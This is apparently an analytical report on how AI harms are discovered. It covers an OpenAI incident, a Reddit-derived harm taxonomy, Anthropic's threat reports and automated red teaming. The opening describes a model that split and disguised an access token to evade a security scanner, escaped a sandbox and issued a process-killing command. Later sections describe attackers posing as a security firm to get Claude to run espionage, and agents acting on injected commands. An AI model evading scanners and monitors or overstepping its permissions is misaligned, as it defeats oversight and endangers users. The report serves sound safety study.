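In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that examined each step separately could have approved them all.

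OpenAI calls these failures novel, meaning that its tests had missed them, but they may still fit an existing category of harm. The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues already has a subdomain for AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, which covers at least part of this behaviour. Hiding a token from a scanner is a more specific category within that subdomain and is much easier to test for.

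Replaying old sessions would probably not have revealed the sandbox escape. Earlier models stopped when they reached the barrier, so their sessions did not show what happens when a model gets past it. A model that imitates a sandbox would also be unlikely to reproduce a weakness that nobody knows about. Staff found the problem by using the real model in a limited trial, where they could monitor and stop it.

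OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. OpenAI found that the model was forgetting instructions during long tasks and trained it to remember them. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user has checked it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, though OpenAI gives no figures. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out before it could run.

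## Harms described in 575,000 Reddit posts

When a stranger turns someone's photograph into fake pornography, the victim appears in chat logs only as the subject of a request, if at all. But the victim may well describe the experience on Reddit, a website where people post in topic forums called subreddits.

Rowe and colleagues at Google built a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts. They filtered 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 down to about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, then organised these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. For most of the reading and sorting, they used one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which cost about $3,500 to run.

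### One post, stage by stage

Suppose the lonely adult in the earlier example has a sister who writes a 150-word post about him. Since his divorce, he has spent his evenings with a companion chatbot that keeps telling him his friends don't care about him. He has stopped answering their messages, and she asks what she can do.

In the first stage, the researchers filtered posts using a prompt they had developed with 124 hand-labelled posts. They ran it on a sample from all active subreddits in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harm. After refining the prompt on another 310 posts, they applied it to 18 months of posts from those subreddits. The sister's post passes because it has more than 50 words, mentions an AI tool and describes a harm. The researchers left out comments, so they would have missed her account if she had written it under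 someone else's post.

The model then codes six features of the post:

- who suffered the harm (her brother)
- who used the AI (also her brother)
- why the author is posting (to get advice)
- how serious the author seems to think the harm is (high)
- what kind of data the harm involved (none in particular)
- which AI capability caused it (conversation, say)

The model uses the post and these codes to write a summary of two or three sentences. For example, it might write that a man has cut off his friends after a chatbot repeatedly disparaged them, and that his sister is worried.

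Next, the model reduces the summary to short concepts, such as "chatbot disparages user's friends", "social isolation" and "dependence on an AI companion". Posts yielded 4.89 concepts on average. Rowe and colleagues report 1.6 million concepts in total, fewer than the roughly 2.8 million this average implies, perhaps because they counted repeated concepts once.

The model merges concepts that mean the same thing, in batches of 200, until 43,000 remain. It might keep "chatbot disparages user's friends" as a separate concept or merge it into "social isolation".

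The researchers rank the merged concepts by how many posts they came from and put the top 20,000 into a single prompt, leaving out the other 23,000. The model arranges the included concepts into categories, each with two to eight subcategories, and writes definitions.

Finally, the model rereads the original post and assigns every label that it gives at least 70% confidence. The sister's post would probably go under "AI Addiction, Dependency, and Over-reliance", which has about 19,100 posts. The definition mentions social isolation but is about compulsive use and attachment, not a chatbot that turns people against their friends. A developer who wrote tests from the definition would probably miss the behavior the sister complained about.

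### The 12 categories

A post can have several labels, so the counts overlap.

| Category | Posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | Failure to follow instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform governance | 77,704 | Wrongly blocked content |
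| Privacy violations | 73,815 | Exposure of personal information |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Treatment of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Faulty smart devices and robots |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | Imitation of artists' styles |

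Rowe and colleagues made the filter broad to avoid missing unfamiliar harms. They accept that many of the posts about frustration are routine complaints that ordinary product improvements could address.

To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. They judged that 35 of the accepted posts described AI harm, which gives the reported precision of 0.70. They found one such post among the rejected ones, which gives the reported recall (the share of relevant posts that the filter caught) of 0.97.

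But the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of all rejected posts described a harm, the filter missed roughly 100,000 such posts, and its recall was about 0.80. Both figures rest on a single post, which is very weak evidence.

A precision of 0.70 also implies that about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe AI harm. The researchers relied on the last stage to remove these, but it put only 21,629 posts under "Other". Many of the rest are probably mislabeled as harms.

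### Checks on the labels

The two researchers also checked 129 labels on 60 posts. They judged 89.2% of the labels correct and found at least one correct label on every post. But before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on whether all, some or none of a post's labels were right for only 71.7% of the posts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same, and an alternative measure gave 0.65.

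Rowe and colleagues attribute the modest agreement to vague posts and to harms without clear boundaries. That is believable, but it means some of the counts depend on whose reading one accepts. The sample also had only about two labels for each category or subcategory, too few to show whether the labels for any one of them are reliable. The researchers checked only the labels the model had assigned and did not look for ones it had missed.

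### Comparison with the MIT AI Risk Repository

Two researchers checked whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues. They agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussion, and ultimately judged 13 covered, 8 partly covered and 3 not covered.

The three missing subdomains are AI welfare and rights, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Weapons development is among the gaps in the partly covered subdomains. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing or partly covered subjects, but too few to justify a subcategory. They point out that people on Reddit mostly write about their own lives, and that a personal experience is hard to connect with something like the concentration of power.

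Moderators' rules may also keep some subjects out of the posts. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that the main subreddit for AI companionship bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, because it derails conversations about relationships. A lack of posts about AI welfare is therefore weak evidence that users don't think about it. Experts often omit AI welfare too, and only 3% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover it.

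Rowe and colleagues also list four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy doesn't include. As explained earlier, matching the old list to the new one doesn't test this. But their published table of matches supports part of the claim, though only part, when read in reverse.

| "Added" harm | Closest match in the MIT taxonomy | New to that taxonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms | Unequal performance across groups; decline in employment quality | No, a finer division |
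| Use of people's data for training without consent | Devaluation of human effort | Mostly a finer division |
| Premature adoption of AI at work | Competitive dynamics, in part | Arguable |
| Grief over lost AI companions | None listed | Arguable |

The grief arguably falls partly under overreliance. Premature adoption at work isn't a subcategory at all. The researchers used the taxonomy only to locate posts, and noticed this pattern themselves when they read samples under "Misleading AI Capabilities and Vendor Hype", which the model had defined as exaggerated marketing. In those posts, employees described managers who ordered them to use AI and left them to correct its output.

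Rowe and colleagues also divide privacy harms into four categories: leaks of personal information, leaks of company secrets, training without consent, and surveillance. They say the MIT taxonomy treats privacy as a single category, but this overstates the difference, since Slattery and colleagues' definition of privacy harm already mentions the loss of confidential intellectual property, and they list surveillance in another subdomain. The finer divisions are still useful. Isolating users' sessions from one another might prevent leaks, but it wouldn't help the users who said software updates kept reversing their choice to opt out of training.

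### Three trends

Posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as more people used tools such as OpenClaw, which can act on a user's computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, a coding agent ran a malicious command hidden in an installation error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer. Users complained that they couldn't tell what an agent had done, or stop it in time. Harm caused by agents is the study's best candidate for a newly arisen harm, because a chatbot without access to a computer can't delete files or run commands. But the researchers did not look for cases before 2025.

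The share of posts about vendor hype, including those about premature adoption at work, grew more steadily over the 18 months.

About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the dataset, fall into the subcategory of grief over AI companions. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Smaller peaks coincided with Character.AI's restrictions on users under 18 in October 2025 and its removal of older models the following spring.

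The researchers' choice of subreddits may exaggerate the first two trends. They picked communities with many posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, which favours those that were complaining at the end of the period. This can't explain the grief trend's peak in August 2025, so that trend is the most convincing of the three.

The number of grief posts doesn't show how many people were grieving, because one person can write several. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from the protest against GPT-4o's removal, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for things like work. Rowe and colleagues don't report how many people wrote the posts they studied, and more than half of their grief posts came from three subreddits. Their section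 on grief quotes one user who said they didn't want an AI friend and only missed the old model's tone.

### How bottom-up the taxonomy is

Rowe and colleagues describe the taxonomy as "entirely bottom-up" because they did not give the model an existing taxonomy. This is true of how the model arranged the concepts, but the concepts came from summaries that the model wrote using the six codes. The researchers had based the codebook partly on earlier categorisations of AI harms, including those of two AI incident databases.

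Some of the codebook's vocabulary seems to have carried over into the finished taxonomy. The codebook listed "digital or physical actuation" as an AI capability, "personally identifiable information" as a type of data and "low" as a level of severity. The taxonomy has "Digital Actuation Risks", "Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Exposure and Leaks" and "Low-Severity Annoyances". Few Reddit users would write "actuation" in a complaint, so that word probably came from the codebook. The model's training data presumably also included writing about AI harms, so the model may have reproduced familiar categories even without the codebook.

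However, the codebook is mainly a set of questions about each post, not a list of harms, and nothing in its published description suggests categories such as gig work or grief for a chatbot. Most of the taxonomy's detail is bottom-up, but its wording and probably some of its divisions are not. The researchers could easily test the codebook's influence by generating new summaries without the codes, building a taxonomy from them and comparing it with the original. They recommend comparing different models and prompts, and say they can't tell how human researchers would have grouped the same posts.

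*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) took an entirely top-down approach, sorting Reddit users' reports about seven chatbots under an existing risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That makes the chatbots easier to compare but leaves no room for a new category.

### What the popularity cut removes

The researchers discarded the 23,000 concepts with the fewest posts, which may have included new harms, since a new harm starts with few posts. The ranking also covers all 18 months together, so a harm that first appeared in June 2026 had only one month of posts, compared with up to 18 for older harms.

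Many of the discarded concepts were probably odd phrases, one-off complaints or mistakes, and a usable taxonomy has to leave some things out. But even a concept in the top 20,000 wouldn't necessarily get its own subcategory. The 47 subcategories represent an average of about 425 concepts each, and the smallest, plagiarism, has 1,324 posts. If 100 people described a chatbot that turned someone against their friends, the model would almost certainly put those posts in a larger subcategory or leave them out.

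The popularity cut therefore works much better for mapping common complaints than for finding new ones. To look for new harms, an analyst could rank concepts by growth instead of total posts, or list those that first appeared in the latest month. An analyst could also look through the 21,629 posts under "Other", which Rowe and colleagues don't describe. Their cost figures include a $68 version built from 12 months of posts, but they publish no comparison with the 18-month version. Comparing the two might reveal subcategories that appeared in only one.

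### The claim of faster detection

Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method shortens the time needed to detect harms "from months to days", because grief posts increased within days of a change to a chatbot. But they ran the analysis in August 2026, a year after the first peak, using subreddits chosen from 2026 data and a category built from all 18 months. Someone running the method in August 2025 would have had neither. The result shows that people complained quickly, which is necessary for early detection, but not that the method would have detected the harm early.

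Others noticed this harm at the time. Lai recounts that protests began within hours and that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. On 8 August 2025 the blogger Simon Willison warned, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, of a "sudden and unpleasant loss" for people who relied on the model for life advice. Four days later, Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users were mourning models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a preprint from the same month, quotes Japanese and English speakers who described losing what felt like a friend.

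*My Boyfriend is AI* reported a cluster of posts about model updates and loss in September 2025, about a year before Rowe and colleagues published their study. The cluster came from applying a method modelled on Clio to 1,506 posts.

They contrast their approach with incident databases that depend on news reports, but such databases aren't necessarily slow. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor collects incidents from the news "in real time". The monitor's entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) is dated 13 February 2026, the month of GPT-4o's final retirement. It records psychological harm and death, and describes the retirement as OpenAI's response to these harms. It doesn't mention that the retirement itself might hurt people. In this case, Reddit was more useful for revealing a different harm than for its speed.

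A fair test would run the method every month on new posts only, record what it flagged and when, and compare those dates with the first press reports and database entries. It would also count false alarms. Running the model would cost only about $190 a month at the study's prices.

### What public complaints show

Public posts are worth reading mainly because they describe harm to people who never used the AI system, and who therefore wouldn't appear as the user in a chatbot's conversation logs. A woman reported that men were editing her old photographs with an AI tool and posting the results under her posts. A patient worried that a clinic's AI note-taker would put errors in their medical record, but feared worse care if they refused it. A delivery worker accepted an order at 2.45pm, but the app set the pickup time at 2.43pm and then marked them as late.

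The posts also describe how people protect themselves. Some had quit jobs where employers monitored them with AI, and others opened AI tools only in private browser tabs. A developer can't learn about these steps from conversations with its own product, especially if people have stopped using it.

However, posters can be wrong about what caused the harm. One job applicant was rejected within five minutes of submitting a recorded interview and concluded that an AI had judged their expressions and intonation. An AI may have done so, or the employer might have used a simple rule about qualifications. Researchers can't tell which from the post, whereas a chat log at least records what the AI system wrote.

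Many posts also describe fears rather than events. Rowe and colleagues deliberately include both, since anxiety can itself be a harm. But a post by a user who fears their therapy chats will leak goes into the same privacy subcategory as a post by one whose information has leaked. The size of that subcategory therefore doesn't show how often leaks occur.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues didn't systematically test their method in languages other than English. They expect the dataset to underrepresent harms to women, older people, non-English speakers and marginalised groups. A scam that cloned grandchildren's voices to steal from their grandparents would probably appear in it only if the grandchildren wrote about it. The researchers recommend trying the same method on support tickets, app reviews or forums in other languages.

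## Threat reports on the misuse of AI systems

People who use AI to defraud or spy on others have no reason to report it on Reddit, and their victims may not know that AI was involved. Researchers can study this kind of misuse by collecting cases that have already become public, and companies can also investigate their own users.

### Misuse in the news

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, studied public cases. They defined misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI in ways that may cause harm, and included attacks on AI systems themselves. This excludes accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact.

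The researchers drafted a taxonomy of tactics from earlier studies, then gathered media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a monitoring tool that covers millions of sources, including social media, and a keyword search of news sites and blogs. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 191 cases remained. Two researchers read each report independently, noted the tactics in it and discussed any disagreements. They expanded the taxonomy as new patterns appeared.

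The result includes ten tactics that exploit what AI systems can do, such as impersonating a real person or creating fake online personas, and nine that attack the systems themselves, such as getting round a model's safeguards. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting ordinary capabilities, and most needed little technical skill. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%).

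Some of the uses weren't plainly malicious. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff had AI invent flattering news stories for her campaign website. Politicians used copies of their own voices to address voters in languages they didn't speak. Activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby Congress about gun violence. Marchal and colleagues point out that such uses often don't break AI companies' rules, so a company that looks only for violations would miss them.

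None of these uses needed a new tactic, however. A recreated voice fits under impersonation or a closely related entry, and an invented news story is falsification. The researchers recorded what was unusual about these uses as "strategies", which combine tactics with a goal. One of these strategies is digital resurrection for advocacy, which the list of tactics alone would not reveal.

The taxonomy also included some attacks that had rarely been seen in real life. Nearly all its examples of attacks on AI systems were research demonstrations, and the researchers found only two real cases: a tool that lets artists spoil their images for AI training and a chatbot without the usual restrictions. Two years later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a criminal who tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its access keys, then tried similar attacks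 on about thirty AI companies in four days. If criminals weren't doing this in 2023, the taxonomy included this harm before it arose.

Cyberattacks were the goal in only about 1% of the data that Marchal and colleagues collected, but hackers may have been using AI unnoticed. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists prefer sensational stories and that companies may keep covert attacks private. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), half of the ten cases were about hacking or malicious software. Some of the difference may come from the year between the two publications, but much of it probably comes from who collected the cases. Fake videos of politicians are made for the public to see, while only the AI company can easily see a hacker asking its chatbot for code.

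### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's largest published analysis of such hackers is the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, released in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what cyberattackers do. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as avoiding detection or collecting data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and every technique has an identifier.

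The analysis had four steps:

1. The team started with accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity.
2. They chose 832 accounts for which they had enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK.
3. They produced a summary of what each account had done.
4. They extracted the techniques described in each summary and matched them to entries in the catalogue.

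Suppose the team reads in a summary that a user had Claude write a file-stealing program and disguise it as an ordinary application. They might record one technique for developing malware, one for disguising it and one for collecting data.

Across all the accounts, they recorded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to mean roughly one technique used by one account.

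Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, which may overstate the number of people involved. In a separate case from Bangladesh, Anthropic found one person using 29 accounts to produce fake news.

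### A score that adds instead of multiplying

The team also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. Its three components are the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they requested, and the observed or potential impact.

A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies its components:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

If any component is zero, the risk is zero. This makes sense for judging whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential will fail. Guru and colleagues added the components instead, because they wanted to know which accounts deserved attention.

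Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and all three have equal weight. A beginner experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a program that can break into computers and spread by itself. The beginner means no harm, so the threat component is 0, but the model's contribution is 0.9 and the potential impact is 0.6. Multiplying the three gives 0, and the company would ignore the case. Averaging them gives 0.5, or 50 out of 100, which is high enough for someone to review the case. The disadvantage of averaging, which the team acknowledges, is that a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to work.

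The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which the team thinks may be partly due to better detection. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high score.

### The highest score and an ordinary profile

One actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group, scored 100. Anthropic first suspected the operation in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of the company's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets, including technology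 companies and government agencies. The attackers persuaded Claude that they were a security firm testing defences, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

The group had the highest risk score in the dataset, but its ATT&CK profile, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, was similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, which means the number of techniques explains roughly 7% of the variation in scores.

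Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the way it combined the techniques. The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let the agent carry out the stages of an attack in sequence and choose each step based on what it had found. ATT&CK has identifiers for the individual actions, but none for an AI system that links them and makes the decisions.

A simplified comparison shows how this information disappears:

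| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | A person | An AI agent |
| Instructions from a person | One for every step | One at the start |
| Time taken | Three weeks | One night |
| ATT&CK profile | Five techniques | The same five techniques |

The two profiles are identical, although a defender would have three weeks to notice the first attacker and only hours to notice the second.

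The team concludes that ATT&CK needs new categories that cut across the existing ones and cover autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Such categories seem better than adding a single technique called "orchestration", which would show that an AI agent had linked some steps together but not which steps it had controlled.

MITRE has a separate catalogue called ATLAS, but it doesn't obviously fill the gap. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*), while GTG-1002 used an AI system to attack other targets.

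### Why everything fitted

All 13,873 observations matched a category in ATT&CK. Because of how the team chose and processed the accounts, this is very weak evidence that the catalogue is complete.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts, and the catalogue covers the activity of 900 but has no entry for what the other 100 did. If analysts keep only the accounts they can map to the catalogue, every account they keep will fit it. Anthropic probably left out most accounts because it knew too little about them. But the same rule would also exclude a well-documented account whose behaviour was entirely new, and that account would be the most useful for finding a new category.

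Something similar can happen within an account. Analysts who read a summary to find ATT&CK techniques may leave out details that aren't techniques, such as the pace of an attack or the fact that nobody was supervising it.

In the Navigator, the only sign of the missing behaviour was that the techniques could not explain GTG-1002's score. Mapping cases onto a fixed list can hide what is new about them, and analysts may miss it unless they have a second measure that doesn't depend on the list.

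The risk score is only partly independent, though. Anthropic had investigated GTG-1002 months before it published the Navigator, and had already called the campaign "AI-orchestrated". Even earlier, in March 2025, it had described Claude as the "orchestrator" of a network of fake social media accounts because Claude decided which posts they should like, share or comment on. So Anthropic already knew about orchestration, and the Navigator showed that ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, can't record it. Analysts elsewhere who rely on ATT&CK will lose the same information.

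One striking case is also weak evidence for a new category. As a better test, analysts could use the techniques to predict a score for each of the 832 accounts, then read the cases whose actual scores were furthest above the prediction. If AI agents were running most of those attacks, the argument for the new category would be much stronger. If not, the cases might reveal some other gap. Analysts could also add a code for "doesn't fit" and report how often they used it.

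Autonomous orchestration is an attack method new to ATT&CK, and it has plausibly arisen only since AI agents became capable enough. It is harder to call it a new harm, because the victims suffer espionage and theft, which Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy already covers under cyberattacks. In a list of harms, it would be at most a subcategory of cyberattacks.

### From three harm areas to seven

Anthropic's three threat reports from 2025 together covered three broad areas, while its September 2026 report covers seven. The table classifies the reports by the main subject of their cases.

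| Harm area | March 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scams and fraud | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influence operations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Surveillance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Biological misuse | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conventional weapons | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation | No | No | No | Yes |

The reports are weak evidence that four kinds of harm appeared in less than a year. The November 2025 report covered only one campaign, so it could hardly have shown a wide range of harms. A case can also fit more than one label. In March 2025, Anthropic described someone who was trying to get into other people's security cameras. It presented this as a case about leaked passwords, but could just as well have classified it as surveillance.

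The September 2026 report says that every surveillance case it describes broke Anthropic's Usage Policy, which prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent. This harm is much older than chatbots. In nearly every case, the operators were working for or with states, and they targeted the same dissidents and diaspora communities that those states had targeted before. One case involved a product similar to one that a February 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in a surveillance company's leaked brochure.

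AI seems to have reduced the number of people needed for surveillance. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. If a lack of staff once protected ordinary people from surveillance, AI could harm people who would not have been watched before. That would be a newly arisen harm for them, even though it belongs to an old category.

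Anthropic introduces its section on conventional weapons by saying it has identified "new categories of threat actors" since November 2025. This claim is about who was misusing Claude and doesn't imply that the harm was new. The six cases include a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success. Anthropic's Usage Policy already prohibited weapons design, and Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy includes weapons development.

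The evidence is also new because an AI company can sometimes see the design work while it is happening, whereas governments and United Nations panels used to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic has since launched classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and powerful explosives. Although the category was new only to Anthropic's reports, it also led the company to build tests of how well its models can do such work.

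**Distillation** means training a model on another model's answers. Companies often use this standard method to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean copying a model's abilities secretly, on a large scale and without permission. It accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this and attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

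Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026, but it notes that OpenAI had been drawing attention to them since early 2025 and that Google had published its own report on them. The three companies agree that the problem exists, but as this case shows, the date a harm first appears in one company's reports is a poor guide to when it began. Marchal and colleagues had also listed "model extraction" in 2024, but they defined it as obtaining a model's internal settings or design, which covers only part of what Anthropic describes.

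Distillation may not belong on a list of harms to people, because it most directly harms Anthropic, which loses a commercial advantage. The company argues that everyone else is at risk too, because its safeguards don't transfer to the copy. In its own research, a copied model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic has a strong interest in stopping its competitors.

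The same section describes a more direct harm. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Some requests contained passwords or confidential company documents. If this account is right, customers of one AI company were unknowingly sending their secrets to another. This is a subcategory of privacy harm that a developer looking for new categories could easily miss under the heading "distillation".

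### What the seven labels leave out

A fixed list can also limit a company's defences, for example against biological misuse. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to concentrate on known weapons that a novice might try to make, so two researchers working on new toxins were able to use Claude with little interference. Anthropic does not claim that either intended harm, and both described largely medical aims. The company concludes that a classifier alone can't separate good from bad uses in this area, and proposes restricting the most capable models to users it has verified.

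Evasion of sanctions and export controls appears in at least two of the reports but has no heading of its own, so someone who read only the headings would not connect the two cases. In August 2025, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, so that their salaries could fund the country's weapons programmes. It called this fraud. In September 2026, it described a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain restricted goods through other countries. It put that case under conventional weapons, although the buyer also worked on a contract to build a hospital.

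A single category for sanctions evasion might help developers, because the warning signs are hard to see in one conversation. Each of the Russian buyer's requests looked like ordinary office work, such as a price enquiry or a list of suppliers. Similarly, each request in the spam network that Anthropic found with Clio was harmless by itself.

A dating scam presents a similar problem. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed that everyone on the apps was human. It also hired real people for tasks such as video calls, to make the apps seem genuine. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to a machine. Anthropic says the scheme used no new technique and compares it to a smaller romance scam from 2025. A finer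 category such as "companion chatbot sold as a human" would help a classifier that reads one conversation at a time only if the classifier were also given information about how the app was advertised.

### Which cases reach a report

Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the "most notable and novel" activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. This selection is sensible for readers who want to learn about new threats, but it makes the reports useless for estimating how common any kind of misuse is. For the same reason, the increase from three harm areas in earlier reports to seven in a later one could reflect a change in what the company found interesting, or in how many investigators it employed.

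The report describes at least 37 groups that Anthropic tracks. The 832 accounts in the Navigator were only some of those banned for cyber misuse in one year. Readers therefore see a small and unrepresentative share of the cases, and they can't tell whether the rest contain harms that the company overlooked or considered not interesting enough to publish.

How investigators find cases narrows the selection further. In the August 2025 report, automated checks recognised one North Korean group from infrastructure that other companies had already identified, while public reports and information from partners led investigators to the fraudulent remote workers. In a later case, a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find someone producing fake grassroots support for politicians in Kenya. All these leads began with something somebody already knew. Open-ended searching is more likely to reveal an unfamiliar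 harm, and it produced some cases, including the theft and extortion campaign that opens the August report. Clio led investigators to one malware developer.

That extortion campaign shows how a case can become a category. A single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, then threatened to publish it. Security researchers had already named this kind of attack "vibe hacking". Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this specific activity, which took much less time than revising a general taxonomy would. But extortion was already a familiar crime, and a classifier built from one case may detect only close imitations of it.

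Investigators also cannot see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers. The Malian surveillance system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further development with Claude but did not shut the system down. In one of the biological cases, an unauthorised service for researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. If Claude is stricter than other models about some harm, Anthropic may find few cases of it because the people responsible use other models instead.

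Outsiders have difficulty checking the reports. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not publish technical details such as internet addresses or prompts with its August 2025 report. The September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists websites, accounts and other traces for many of its cases, which other companies can look for in their own data. It also cites some sources that readers can compare, including a July 2026 Microsoft report on how one group attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi.

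Incident databases are an obvious place to combine such cases, but they also have gaps. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports in the AI Incident Database contain only basic facts such as the date and the people harmed. Contributors fill in the optional fields for the type of harm inconsistently. In 2024, Marchal and colleagues suggested a system like aviation's, in which organisations share anonymised safety data. Researchers could then check whether a pattern that looks new to one company is already known to another.

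Companies could also say more about the cases they don't publish. Anthropic reports in its biology section that it examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. This rough count gives readers some idea of what the investigators reviewed before choosing their examples. The report gives no comparable figure for surveillance or conventional weapons.

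## Automated red teaming within fixed harm categories

Threat reports describe misuse that has already happened. Developers also red-team their models before release by trying to make them misbehave. In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third model judges whether the answers are harmful.

A prompt-writing model trained only to elicit harmful responses soon repeats its best prompt with small changes, so researchers also require variety. Whether the system can find a harm outside the listed categories depends on how they define variety.

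### A grid with one prompt in each cell

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the researchers have chosen. In the version called MAP-Elites, they draw a grid and keep the best solution found for each cell. A small grid for red teaming might have harm categories as rows and styles of request as columns. Each number shows how harmful the reply to the cell's best prompt was, from 0 to 1:

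| | Formal wording | Informal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.6 | Empty |
| Self-harm | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The generator might rewrite the formal fraud prompt as an informal one about privacy. If the reply scores 0.4, the new prompt fills the empty cell, and a later prompt can replace it only if its reply scores higher. Prompts compete only within their own cell, so a very successful fraud prompt can't replace prompts in other cells.

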